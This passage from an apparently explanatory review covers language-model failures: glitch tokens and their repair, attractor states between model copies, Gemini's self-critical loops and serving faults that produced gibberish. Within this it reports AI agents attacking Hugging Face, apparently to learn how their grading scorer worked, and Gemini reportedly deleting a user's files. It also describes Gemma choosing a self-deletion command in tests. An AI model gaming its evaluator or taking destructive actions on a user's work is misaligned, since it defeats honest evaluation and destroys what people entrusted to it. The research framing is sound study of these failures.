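Li and colleagues tested seven models on three tasks: repeating a token, spelling it with hyphens and counting its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of these tasks with it, and they found 7,895. Three of the researchers then sorted the tokens by hand, according to what they looked like and the replies they provoked.

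The glitch tokens fell into five groups: joined words such as "ByPrimaryKey", meaningless letter strings such as "davidjl", strings of symbols, mixtures of letters and symbols, and tokens with characters outside the basic English set. Symbol strings were the largest group for GPT-4, at 48 percent. For Llama 2 7B, the largest group was tokens with characters outside the basic English set, at 46 percent.

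The next table shows the replies to failed repetition requests.

| Reply | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 53.2% | 80.2% | 72.4% | 29.7% |
| The request again, or part of it | 24.4% | 16.2% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| A misspelling | 12.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| An unrelated word | 9.7% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| A refusal | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

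Random characters were usually the most common reply to glitch tokens, because many of the tokens were themselves strings of symbols. Unrelated words like "distribute", the replies that made glitch tokens famous, were among the rarest. Li and colleagues also found that replies to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for replies to normal tokens.

Many of these tokens probably appeared often in the training data. Llama 2 13B repeated the German word "wurden" as "werden", a form of the same verb, and spelled "marzo" as "m-a-r-c-h-o", apparently mixing in the English word "March". Those mistakes suggest that the model had learned what the words meant. GPT-4 said that "(String" has eight characters when it has seven, which could just be a counting error. One of the tokens it refused to repeat was a slur, and that refusal more likely came from safety training than from too little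 exposure to the token.

Two other results fit this interpretation. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 shared only about a third of their glitch tokens, although they have the same tokenizer and training text. Glitch tokens also made up more than 2 percent of the tokens in three widely used collections of instructions and conversations. Tokens that were nearly absent from training would not usually be so common in ordinary text.

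### Searching by uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, look for tokens that make a model unsure of its next word. They ask the model to repeat token *t* and calculate the entropy of its prediction:

H(t) = −Σ_v P(v) log P(v),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. If the model gives one token a probability of 99 percent and another 1 percent, the entropy is about 0.06. If it spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, the entropy is 4.6.

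GlitchMiner starts from one token and finds its 32 nearest neighbors among the embeddings. It uses the slope of the entropy to estimate which neighbors would produce the most uncertainty, then tests the top eight. The one that produces the most uncertainty becomes the next starting point. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in three different prompts.

Across ten models, the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner tested included 612 glitch tokens on average. Land and Bartolo's ranking found 554 with the same number of tests, and a clustering tool by Li and colleagues found 41. But on Llama 3.1 8B, Land and Bartolo's ranking found more than GlitchMiner, 664 compared with 568.

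Glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal tokens in all ten models, which supports Rumbelow and Watkins' guess that near-ties cause the changing replies. Wu and colleagues don't say whether these glitch tokens came from their own search, which favors uncertain tokens and would exaggerate the difference. High entropy would also fit a partial reversion to Kang and colleagues' optimal constant solution, though that wouldn't explain a consistent reply as specific as "distribute".

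### How common glitch tokens are in current models

More recent models still have glitch tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every token in ten public models with the three tasks that Li and colleagues used. The share of tokens that failed at least one task ranged from 11.9 percent for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5 percent for an older Mistral model.

These rates look far higher than Land and Bartolo's, but the tests differ. The table compares results for two closely related models with vocabularies of the same size.

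| Model and study | What counts as a failure | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in every repetition prompt, among the most suspicious 2% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tang and colleagues | Fails to repeat the token exactly | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tang and colleagues | Fails to repeat or spell it | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tang and colleagues | Fails to repeat, spell or count it | 17.2% |

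A model could give the right token a probability of 30 percent but choose another one, which would fail the exact repetition test and easily pass Land and Bartolo's. Their figure is the better estimate of how many tokens had almost no training. The higher figures from exact repetition tests measure how often a model mishandles a token for any reason. Neither kind of figure measures whether glitch tokens have become more or less common over time.

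Tang and colleagues also say that the problem persists in GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, but they rely on a bug report and two posts on the forum LessWrong, which are much weaker evidence than their measurements of public models. The bug report's title describes an endless repetition loop, which need not involve a glitch token.

### Repair by another route through the vocabulary

Earlier repairs changed the model's internal activity or its weights. Tang and colleagues instead replace a glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text, leaving the network unchanged. In their example, a model mistook "fortawesome" for a game about building forts, but correctly described it as an icon library when the name contained a space. With their method, the user can still type "fortawesome" and the model receives ordinary tokens.

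Deleting the rule that creates a glitch token can fix that token, but it can also break normal tokens that depend on the same rule. In Qwen3.8-27B, the fragment "rastructure" is a glitch token and also a step in building the normal token "Infrastructure". Deleting the rules for all glitch tokens fixed 41 percent of those tokens but made 6.5 percent of normal tokens fail. Because there are far more normal tokens, the overall failure rate rose from 11.9 to 12.7 percent.

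GlitchPatch therefore searches for a separate replacement for each glitch token. It tries possible splits on 12 test questions and scores each one:

U = (fixed / 12) − 2 × (broken / passed before) − 0.02 × (added tokens / 8).

Here "fixed" is the number of previously failed questions that the model now answers correctly, and "broken" is the number of previously correct answers that are now wrong. If a model originally passed four of the 12 questions, a split that fixes six, breaks one and adds two tokens scores 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.005, just below zero, and GlitchPatch rejects it. Another split that also fixes six and adds two tokens, but breaks none, scores 0.495 and must pass further tests before GlitchPatch uses it.

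On average, this repaired 85.1 percent of glitch tokens and reduced the share of failing tokens from 14.9 to 2.3 percent. Normal tokens can't get worse on these tests, because the system never replaces them. The best earlier method, which adds a small trained component to the network, repaired 70.7 percent.

The repair worked without changing the weights or the user's text, so in most cases the network could already do the task and only the token prevented it. A model that wanted to avoid a request or insult the user would have the same reason to do so whichever tokens represented the words. However, Tang and colleagues mainly measured repeating, spelling and counting, and did not test whether the repair would also stop GPT-3's insults.

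### Familiar pieces in an unfamiliar order

The repair depends on models coping with non-canonical tokenizations, which split text differently than the tokenizer normally does. For example, a model that has nearly always received "Hello" as a single token might receive it as five separate letters. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Tang and colleagues cite, found that models can often handle such input without further training. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) report that this ability varies between languages.

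In one test, Tang and colleagues split glitch tokens into single characters or bytes. Models rarely see whole words in this form, yet between 48 and 54 percent of the tokens then passed all three tasks, depending on the model. Each letter is a well-trained token, even if the sequence is unusual. Unfamiliar input alone therefore doesn't make a model collapse, as the small effect of typing errors on exam scores also showed. An under-trained token is a more serious problem because the network was never properly trained to process its vector.

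### Traces of learning

There is good evidence that many of the original glitch tokens had some training. Lao Mein (2024), in *Glitch Token Catalog*, searched OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and found sources for almost all of the original tokens, often in odd contexts. Some glitch tokens may have had no training at all, in which case their vectors would contain nothing about the strings they stand for.

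One example is " practition", a piece of "practitioner". OpenWebText contains only 13 instances of it as a separate token, mostly in misspellings such as "practitioneer" or in words broken across lines. Correct spellings produce the longer token " practitioner" instead. A model trained on this text would have learned that " practition" precedes a typing error, which doesn't help it repeat the string when asked.

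OpenWebText differs from GPT-2's training data, so a string missing from one may still have been in the other. Lao Mein found no instance of "cffffcc" in OpenWebText, yet GPT-2 almost always continued this token with "00" and then computer code. The completed string includes the code for yellow text in the game World of Warcraft, so GPT-2 must have learned it somewhere.

The wrong answers also partly match the right ones. davinci-instruct-beta repeated "InstoreAndOnline" as "Institute" and "Instruction", and text-davinci-003 spelled "StreamerBot" as "S-t-r-e-a-m-e-r". Willison reports that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". A token's embedding starts as random numbers, so any real knowledge of its spelling must come from training. Eight correct letters in a row are hard to attribute to luck, though some of the other matches could be coincidences that people noticed because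 they were striking.

The consistency of some replies is weaker evidence that the models had learned something about the token. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 both repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", while text-davinci-002 reportedly said "disperse". The pretrained model they came from, code-davinci-002, often produced both words. Neither word has any obvious connection to the Reddit user behind the name or to that user's interest in counting. Even a completely untrained vector would give the same answer each time if one continuation were clearly more probable than the rest, and models derived from the same network would inherit the vector and much of the network's response to it. The shared answer therefore shows that the models are related.

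Land and Bartolo's results also give reason not to assume that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is untrained in every model. It failed their test in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, but was not among the confirmed tokens for GPT-2 itself.

### The " petertodd" completions

The most elaborate claims about what models associate with glitch tokens concern " petertodd", which almost certainly comes from the online name of a cryptocurrency developer. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat the token, the model spelled out "nothing is fair in this world of madness". Other GPT-3 completions mentioned gods and superhuman beings, and some readers saw a sinister character in them. *Glitch Tokens* (Raemon and CronoDAS, 2023), on LessWrong, lists several more posts that Watkins later wrote about the token.

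Some of the associations suggest learning. GPT-3 often mentioned Bitcoin and online disputes in connection with " petertodd", which fits the developer's public life. The network received a single vector rather than the letters of his name, so unless the prompt contained other clues, it must have learned the connection from text that included the token. " Leilan" is the name of a fire-dragon goddess in a mobile game. Before the February patch, ChatGPT consistently described her as a moon goddess, which is wrong in detail but close enough to suggest that it had learned from text in the game or about it.

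The evidence that " petertodd" evokes a stable, sinister character is much weaker. The published examples are selected completions, and some of the prompts asked GPT-3 to write about a character, which makes an invented one more likely. The same token also led davinci-instruct-beta to spell out "nuts and balls" and "nutman", neither of which is sinister. To show that the token has a special meaning for a model, researchers would need to run the same prompts with other rare names, and with random vectors of similar length, and have people rate the outputs without knowing which input produced them. GPT-2 and GPT-J have public weights, so anyone could still run that comparison on them.

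## Observation: models talking to each other and failures in public use

The " petertodd" completions began with a token that GPT-3 could not handle. Two copies of a model can also produce strange text after an ordinary opening if they talk to each other for long enough. Researchers use the term "attractor state" for a theme or pattern that such conversations tend to drift toward. The copies often have no task, so these conversations seem a good place to look for goals of the model's own.

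### Thirty turns without a task

aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2026), in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connected two copies of the same model for 30 turns. The system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, was "You are a helpful assistant". The five opening prompts set no topic. One of them was "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." Each model ended up in roughly the same place from all five.

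OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drifted toward building frameworks and procedures. In one conversation, the copies worked through several versions of a "Growth Contract" for career planning, and each asked the other for personal details to tailor the plan. Neither had any, so one copy eventually picked engineering and proposed some projects. One might expect this from two assistants without a user, since each offered structured help and treated the other as the person who needed it.

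xAI's Grok ended in mystical word salad. In another model's conversations, farewells took up 30 to 50 percent of the turns and shrank from paragraphs to single words, then to punctuation.

Claude Opus 4.5 got less stuck. Its copies discussed self-awareness, agreed that they had reached a natural end and exchanged empty messages, until one wrote that the silence was a loop too. A reader of the published transcripts questioned whether these runs used the stated system prompt, because both copies wrote from the start as if they were talking to another AI. A different prompt could explain part of the difference between the models.

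Giving the copies a topic didn't always prevent the drift. When the opening prompt asked GPT-5.2 to discuss climbing, the conversation moved from climbing styles to how gyms grade routes, and ended with the copies repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale" to each other. Each copy reads the other's messages as input, so a phrase can reinforce itself across a conversation and form a repetition loop, much as it does within a single text.

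In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two different models, rather than copies of the same one, talked to each other without system instructions, and many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps. The study limited replies to 50 tokens, which cut sentences short and may have affected the result.

### Does each model have its own destination?

Five conversations per model are too few to establish a stable pattern. Ko and Geiping (2026) ran a larger test in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, in which two copies of a model took opposite sides in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted every reply into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its content, subtracted the average vector for each topic, and compared the resulting vectors for the models' final replies.

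Their separation score for model A is

S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A).

Here *d*²(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final replies and those of B, the nearest other model. *W*(A) is the average squared distance of A's final replies from their own center. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping interpret any value above 1 as separation.

That threshold is too low, because *d*² equals *W*(A) + *W*(B) plus the squared distance between the two centers. Two models whose final replies had the same center and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence, because selected models returned to similar regions in three separate runs. The models also still drew apart when both copies had a neutral role instead of a side to defend. Each model does seem to end up in a characteristic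 region, but some of these regions probably overlap a good deal.

Where a conversation ends up also depends on which models take part. When different models debated, Claude Haiku drew others toward its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

### One model at several stages of training

Attractor states may occur because a long conversation with no user takes a model off-distribution, and the model then falls back on what it learned in pretraining. To test this, aryaj and colleagues ran the same conversations on OLMo 3, which has saved versions from several stages of training. The table shows their results.

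| Stage of training | Conversations between two copies |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, step 1,000 | Repeat lists of safety policies, with growing chains of postscripts |
| Instruction tuning, step 6,000 | All five lock into an exact two-turn cycle |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | More varied, including programming tutorials and a fantasy story with a developing plot |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | Richest content, including physics and gene editing |
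| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Four of five end in short meditative phrases |

Later training seems to have supplied much of the material in these loops, though the tendency to copy may still come from pretraining. At step 6,000, the copies sent each other the same paragraphs word for word, and the published example is an offer of help, the kind of text models learn to write in instruction tuning. The meditative phrases became common only late in reinforcement learning.

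Loops were worst partway through training and became less common when the training changed. The finished OLMo models had no clear attractor state, although some of their conversations ended in long exchanges of differently worded farewells. Each stage had only about five conversations, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

The best-documented attractor state was seen in an older model, Claude Opus 4. Its system card, a technical report Anthropic published in May 2025, includes an analysis of 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies of the model, with open prompts much like those in the later study. In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence, then thanked each other profusely. Most conversations reached spiritual themes by the end, often with Sanskrit words,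 emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average.

At least one conversation also contained extreme repetition, with 2,725 spiral emoji in a single transcript. The average was 15 per transcript, or about 3,000 in all 200, so this one conversation produced roughly 91 percent of them. Loops on this scale were rare, although nearly all the conversations drifted toward spiritual themes.

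Anthropic calls the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way. In automated safety tests, about 13 percent of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns, even though the model had been given specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful.

In one variation of the experiment, the copies could end the conversation whenever they liked. They did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual material began. This suggests that the model was not seeking the blissful state, because a model seeking it would have had a reason to continue.

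Anthropic also showed Claude the transcripts, and Claude described the conversations as positive and worth continuing. This is much weaker evidence of a goal, because Claude could describe many kinds of conversation that way without having steered toward them.

Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, offers an explanation that requires no goal. A bias too small to notice in a single reply can grow large when a model keeps building on its own output. If each turn increased the amount of spiritual language by 10 percent, for example, the amount would roughly double in seven turns and grow about 17-fold in 30. Such gradual growth would explain why the shorter conversations ended normally. This explanation doesn't rule out a preference, though, because a slight preference for spiritual themes would grow in the same way.

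The setup also affects the outcome. aryaj and colleagues found that Claude began discussing consciousness after about 20 turns in a simulated forum for AI agents. But *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, an informal weekend experiment, describes instances of Claude that argued about which of them was the real one, or realized that they were inside a test program and began greeting its human operator.

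### Telling GPT-5.2 not to design systems

If a system has a goal, blocking its usual route should make it look for another. aryaj and colleagues tried a version of this test with GPT-5.2. Their system prompt asked for a natural conversation and included nine prohibitions, which covered frameworks, numbered versions, decision trees and several other things the model tended to produce.

The copies first discussed why busy people can feel dissatisfied. By turn 22, one was offering to help a hypothetical person through a branching system of choices. The other copy had to pick one word for the person's difficulty and one for the type of work, and the system would then assign a ten-minute task. The last message gave rules for writing a single paragraph, including a list of words to avoid.

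GPT-5.2 had therefore returned to designing systems in a form that looked rather different. This is better evidence of a goal than a loop that resumes with the same words, since copying earlier text can't easily explain it. But if training had given the model a habit of turning every problem into steps, it would also turn a conversation about dissatisfaction into a procedure, whether or not it was trying to produce one. The goal and the habit would be hard to tell apart with the agent-and-device test because they would lead to nearly the same text.

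The block was also weak, because a prohibition in the prompt does not make any token impossible and the instruction became a smaller part of the input as the conversation grew. Listing the forbidden things may even have made them more likely, since it put words such as "frameworks" and "protocols" in the model's input from the beginning.

A second test favors habit over a desire to build frameworks as the explanation. Given the same prohibitions and an opening prompt about climbing, GPT-5.2 stayed on climbing in all three runs. It analyzed a fall as a chain of causes, from a slight swing of the body to an overloaded hand, much as it would analyze a faulty procedure. It kept its usual way of reasoning but started no project, although a system that wanted to build frameworks could have designed a training plan.

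Grok gave a similar result when the researchers had one copy play a user who needed help with a spreadsheet. The conversation moved on to fantasy football and video games and became increasingly frantic, with capital letters and emoji. None of it was mystical, so Grok's attractor state may have more to do with escalation than with any particular subject.

A habit is the better explanation for GPT-5.2's behavior, but the evidence is weak. The post describes only one conversation that had both the prohibitions and an open topic. The researchers also didn't change what the behavior would achieve, for example by telling the copies that someone had already built the system they were designing. If the model's goal was for the system to exist, it would then have less reason to continue, whereas a habit should persist.

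### Gemini calls itself a disgrace

Failures in public use occur during real tasks, but under uncontrolled conditions. In July 2025, a Reddit user described leaving Google's Gemini to debug a compiler in the code editor Cursor. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes the log the user found afterwards. Gemini's comments were hopeful after the first attempt but grew increasingly despondent over more than 20 further failures. In its final report, it called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually all possible and impossible universes. It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

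The list of disgraces repeats a pattern with one changing part, which is degenerate text in Ivgi and colleagues' narrow sense. The exact repetition came later and may need a separate explanation. Programmers often criticize themselves online when they can't fix a bug, and a commenter cited in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling* (2025) suggested that Gemini had learned to write this way from them. By the end of the session, the model's input was also full of failed tests and its own complaints, which made another complaint likely. Once the same sentence had recurred a few times, self-reinforcement could have sustained the repetition.

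The log is consistent with the model writing a familiar kind of human text and then getting stuck in a loop, although nobody outside Google could check this by repeating the session with a changed prompt. The despair looks most like evidence of an inner state or a motive, but the repetition did nothing to repair the compiler, and a system that only wanted to abandon the task could have ended its report.

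Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product work on Google's AI tools, responded on August 7 that this was an "annoying infinite looping bug" and that Google was working on a fix. Calling it a bug leaves open whether the cause was the trained network, the decoding settings or the software that kept prompting Gemini to try again. According to PC Gamer, Kilpatrick had not followed up when its article appeared.

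Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) mentions several similar reports from other users over two months. In one case that Engadget describes, Gemini also deleted the files it had created. When a writer at Android Authority asked Gemini about the problem, it called the behavior an infinite looping bug, as Kilpatrick had. But it also referred to news coverage, so its answer was probably not independent of his.

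### A model that writes "stop looping" and continues

A model's comments on its own repetition may have little effect on what it does next, as a transcript from GPT-5.4-mini shows. A user asked for a tool that draws dependency graphs, which map how the parts of a program rely on each other. In *What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, lmccall reports that the answer named a tool called Repotoire about 40 times. Many of the repeats came with remarks such as "skip repetition", "stop looping" and "broken loop again".

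The model moved away from Repotoire once, after a remark that mentioned another tool, Depwire. It recommended Depwire and described it normally for several lines, then returned to Repotoire under the next heading. The model could still write a suitable entry, so it probably had not lost all competence.

The corrections may have made the loop worse. Nearly all contained the word "Repotoire", and most began with the same arrow, so they kept adding copies of the pattern. This explanation would fit Xu and colleagues' measurements, but the transcript alone can't confirm it.

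A forum user guessed that the model was trying to correct itself mid-answer and advised asking for a fixed number of items without commentary. That may be good advice, but the thread includes no test of it. The post covers a single conversation and omits the full prompt and the decoding settings. It is still a clear example of a stated intention that did not control the output, as with the reasoning models that gave a reason to stop and then continued.

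### Gibberish from ChatGPT and Grok

ChatGPT began sending users nonsense on February 20, 2024. A news report in the AI Incident Database (2024) describes replies that mixed Spanish and English, invented words or repeated phrases. One reply quoted in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* (2024) included the phrase "grape-turn-tooth" and later repeated "Happy listening!" without stopping.

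OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) reports that a change meant to improve the service introduced a fault in the step where the system chooses tokens. On certain chip configurations, the inference kernels, the small programs that carry out a network's calculations on graphics chips, gave incorrect results, so the system chose slightly wrong tokens. OpenAI reported that it had identified the problem seven minutes after it announced an investigation, and that ChatGPT was operating normally about seven and a half hours later.

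The trained network was thus not the source of this failure, but the output included both word salad and a repetition loop. The loop would be easy to mistake for one that began in the network. The wrong tokens may have created a context unlike anything in training, and the network may then have responded by repeating itself. OpenAI did not discuss the loops separately in its account.

Grok's failure in August 2026 looked similar, but xAI has not published a technical explanation. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* cites a user who asked for a PDF and received a reply that began "match it without and your they and two for planets". TechCrunch, which first reported the problem, could not reproduce it. According to TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web*, replies typically began sensibly and then became incoherent, and the reports faded by the end of the week.

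The fault seemed to affect only direct requests on the Grok website. Summarizing TechCrunch's reporting in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, Сизов (2026) notes that the Grok account on X was unaffected, that refreshing the session often helped and that xAI did not answer a request for comment. The pattern would fit a serving fault, meaning an error in the software or hardware that runs the model. But it isn't conclusive, because the affected users were on a version called Grok Lite, which may use a different network or different settings.

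The only quoted explanation came from the Grok account on X, which called the replies a "rare temporary generation glitch". Grok generates that account's replies, and a chatbot has no special access to the causes of its own failures. The OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that xAI acknowledged a temporary bug. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and may have mistaken the chatbot's reply for a company statement.

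### The same network on different servers

An engineer can separate a serving fault from the behavior of a trained model by running the same network on different servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which comes close to this comparison, attributes several weeks of poor answers from Claude to three faults in the company's serving systems.

| Fault | What went wrong | Known effect | Main period in 2025 |
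|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | August 5 to September 4 |
| Corrupted output | Some unsuitable tokens got a high probability | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, errors in code | August 25 to September 2 |
| Faulty token selection | The system sometimes dropped the most probable token | Confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5 | Late August to September 4 |

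The second and third faults did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms. Those platforms offered the same models, which suggests that the faults came from Anthropic's own servers and not from anything Claude had learned.

The third fault is the simplest example of how good probabilities can lead to bad text. If the system drops "girl" in the earlier example about Jane and rescales the rest, "woman" rises from 20 to 67 percent and "spoon" from 2 to about 7. Senseless words become more than three times as likely, even though the network calculated the original probabilities correctly.

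A workaround had partly hidden this fault. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero, because steps of the calculation that used different numerical precision could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate error in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. This error could depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

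Anthropic's usual tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A failure can therefore depend on both the serving fault, which supplies a wrong token, and the network's training, which affects whether the text returns to normal or gets worse. At least some of ChatGPT's replies in 2024 stayed incoherent instead of recovering.

Some failures fall between the two categories. When Kim and colleagues' speech models lost the first entry in their memory, the software was working as designed, but the network produced gibberish without that entry. Either different software or more varied training might have prevented this.

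### What users' reports leave out

People post strange conversations and rarely post ordinary ones, so a handful of reports about Gemini could come from a few failures or a great many. Anthropic could give the 0.8 percent figure for misrouted requests because it had records of all requests. Users saw only some bad answers, and the company says their reports did not point to a single cause.

A random sample can provide a base rate, at least for behavior that a program can recognize. The Claude Opus 4 system card describes an automated search of 250,000 conversations from early testing, which flagged 1,382 (0.55 percent) for signs of apparent distress. About 3.3 percent of those, or roughly 46 conversations, belonged to a group in which Claude had repeatedly failed at technical analysis. That is about one in 5,400 of all the conversations searched. The figure can't be applied to Gemini, and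 it covers expressions of distress rather than loops, but it shows that such text can be rare even when striking examples are easy to find.

Counting loops also requires a definition. Kim and colleagues counted repetition only when the share of repeated four-word sequences reached 30 percent in two consecutive windows of 32 words. They counted silence only when a model produced fewer than three words a minute for two consecutive minutes. They identified gibberish by using another AI model as a judge and measuring the speech model's uncertainty about its next token. Users who post screenshots have no common standard, so their reports of "looping" may describe quite different failures.

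Temperature affects how often a model loops, and a code editor such as Cursor adds its own instructions and feeds error messages back to the model. With these details missing, another person can't repeat the failure or change one condition at a time.

Sometimes a report does not establish that a language model was responsible. *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out* (McNeal, 2026) describes complaints over the previous month that Amazon's voice assistant had repeated the word "la" for several minutes. A model in a repetition loop could have generated each "la" as a new token, or the software that plays the sound could have repeated a single clip. A recording of the speaker would sound much the same in either case.

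## Whether these failures are dangerous

A voice assistant that repeats "la" for minutes is a nuisance, and failures of this kind are generally likely to do limited harm. When a system has only lost competence, the only risks Langosco and colleagues see are "accidents due to incompetence". They point out that a system that competently pursues a wrong goal is more dangerous, because it can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes and may have a reason to deceive its operators or stop them from shutting it down.

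Repetition loops fit this argument well. A reader can recognize one at a glance, a short program can detect it once the same string has repeated often enough, and a length limit ends it. Loops also don't counteract attempts to correct them. Duan and colleagues ended most of the loops they tried to stop by instructing the model to conclude, and Kim and colleagues prevented the gibberish in their speech models by keeping a single memory entry.

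Goal-directed misbehavior looks very different from these failures. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work. An agent with an aim like that has a reason to try another route when somebody blocks the first, while a model stuck repeating a sentence about a lunar crater does not.

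### Harms that take one step

Accidents can still cause a lot of harm. The argument for low risk is stronger for harms that require many correct steps in a row, such as breaking into a well-defended company, than for harms that take one step, such as deleting a folder. An agent that picks at random from ten possible actions will complete a particular ten-step sequence about once in 10 billion tries, but it will take a particular single action about once in ten. The danger from an incoherent system therefore depends heavily on which irreversible actions its operators let it take in one step.

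The best-known possible example of such an accident is from June 2025, when Gemini reportedly deleted a user's project after repeatedly criticizing itself. Duncan Haldane posted a screenshot on X, and the blog post *Self-loathing AI* (2025) reproduces its text. Gemini called the code cursed and itself a fool, advised the user to find a more competent assistant, and ended with "I will now delete all the files I created."

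Engadget reports that Gemini deleted the files after announcing that it would. But the screenshot ends at the announcement, and a model's stated intentions don't reliably predict what it does next. Some models wrote "stop looping" and then kept looping. The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* covers Gemini's self-loathing statements from June to early August 2025 and mentions no lost files. The deletion is plausible, since Gemini was working with the files at the time, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. Google DeepMind later said it had made some updates while it worked on a permanent solution, according to Windows Central's *Google Gemini calls itself a disgrace to coders* (2025).

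Even if Gemini did delete the files, the deletion was not degenerate text. The announcement is grammatical, and a person who had given up on a project might also delete it. Another report of lost files involves no spiral. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes a product manager who lost files while trying out a Google tool that can run commands on the user's computer. The AI Incident Database attributes that loss to a misinterpreted sequence of commands, which is an ordinary mistake.

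### Spirals under controlled conditions

The best evidence on self-critical spirals now comes from experiments. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks, including unsolvable number puzzles, and rejected every answer for several turns, usually with a neutral remark such as "No, that's not right. Try again." They collected 4,000 responses per model and had Claude Sonnet 4 score each one for frustration from 0 to 10.

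Gemma 3 27B, a public model from Google, scored 5 or more in 35 percent of its responses. In the eight-turn conversations the figure was over 70 percent, while every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families stayed below 1 percent. Gemma's highest-scoring responses broke down into ungrammatical capitals and rows of sad faces. The two Gemini models criticized themselves but remained coherent.

The cause seems to be post-training. Soligo and colleagues had pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models continue the same partial answers. The pretrained versions behaved similarly. From a neutral opening, tuned Gemma introduced strong frustration in 6 percent of its continuations, compared with 2 percent for pretrained Gemma and none for tuned Qwen or OLMo. This weakens the suggestion that Gemini produces such text because programmers complain online. All of these models were presumably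 pretrained on such complaints, but only Gemma's post-training amplified the frustration.

A follow-up, *Gemma Gets Help* (Shah and Africa, 2026), is more relevant to accidents. It extended the rejections to 20 turns and told Gemma that it could use a command to delete itself if it became too frustrated. Gemma wrote the command in 49 percent of conversations about math puzzles and 36 percent of those that began with ordinary user requests. It almost never wrote the command when the user accepted its answers.

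These percentages need some caution. The offer named frustration as the occasion for the command, so the command was an obvious continuation for a model already writing like a frustrated person. The post also describes the offer both as part of the system prompt and as something added after the twentieth turn. The percentages measure how often Gemma wrote the command in a test conversation, which is quite different from an agent destroying somebody's work. Still, this is a repeatable case in which a long run of failures made a model much more likely to choose a drastic action.

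Shah and Africa also tested whether the model's own complaints keep the spiral going, as self-reinforcement would predict. They took conversations in which Gemma had become frustrated and rewrote its earlier replies in calm language. When the rejections resumed, high frustration returned within five to seven turns. The spiral seems to return as long as the user keeps rejecting the answers, unlike the crater loop, in which repeated text led to more repetition. A filter that removes repeated text would therefore do little to stop the spiral.

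Further training worked much better. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles, and the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35 to 0.3 percent across all their tests, with no loss on measures of math and reasoning. Shah and Africa used a different training method to reduce use of the deletion command to zero on math puzzles and 1.6 percent on ordinary requests. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, Dhoot, Shah and Africa (2026) could not provoke the spirals in a newer Gemma model, although they found no clear reason for the change. So far, developers seem able to correct the habit, which supports the case for low risk.

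### Runaway output and leaked text

A loop can be costly without a single wrong action, because every token takes computing time. Loops that run to the length limit cost the most. If a share *p* of outputs loop up to a limit of *L* tokens, and normal outputs average *l* tokens, the share of all computed tokens that goes to loops is

wasted share = pL / (pL + (1 − p)l).

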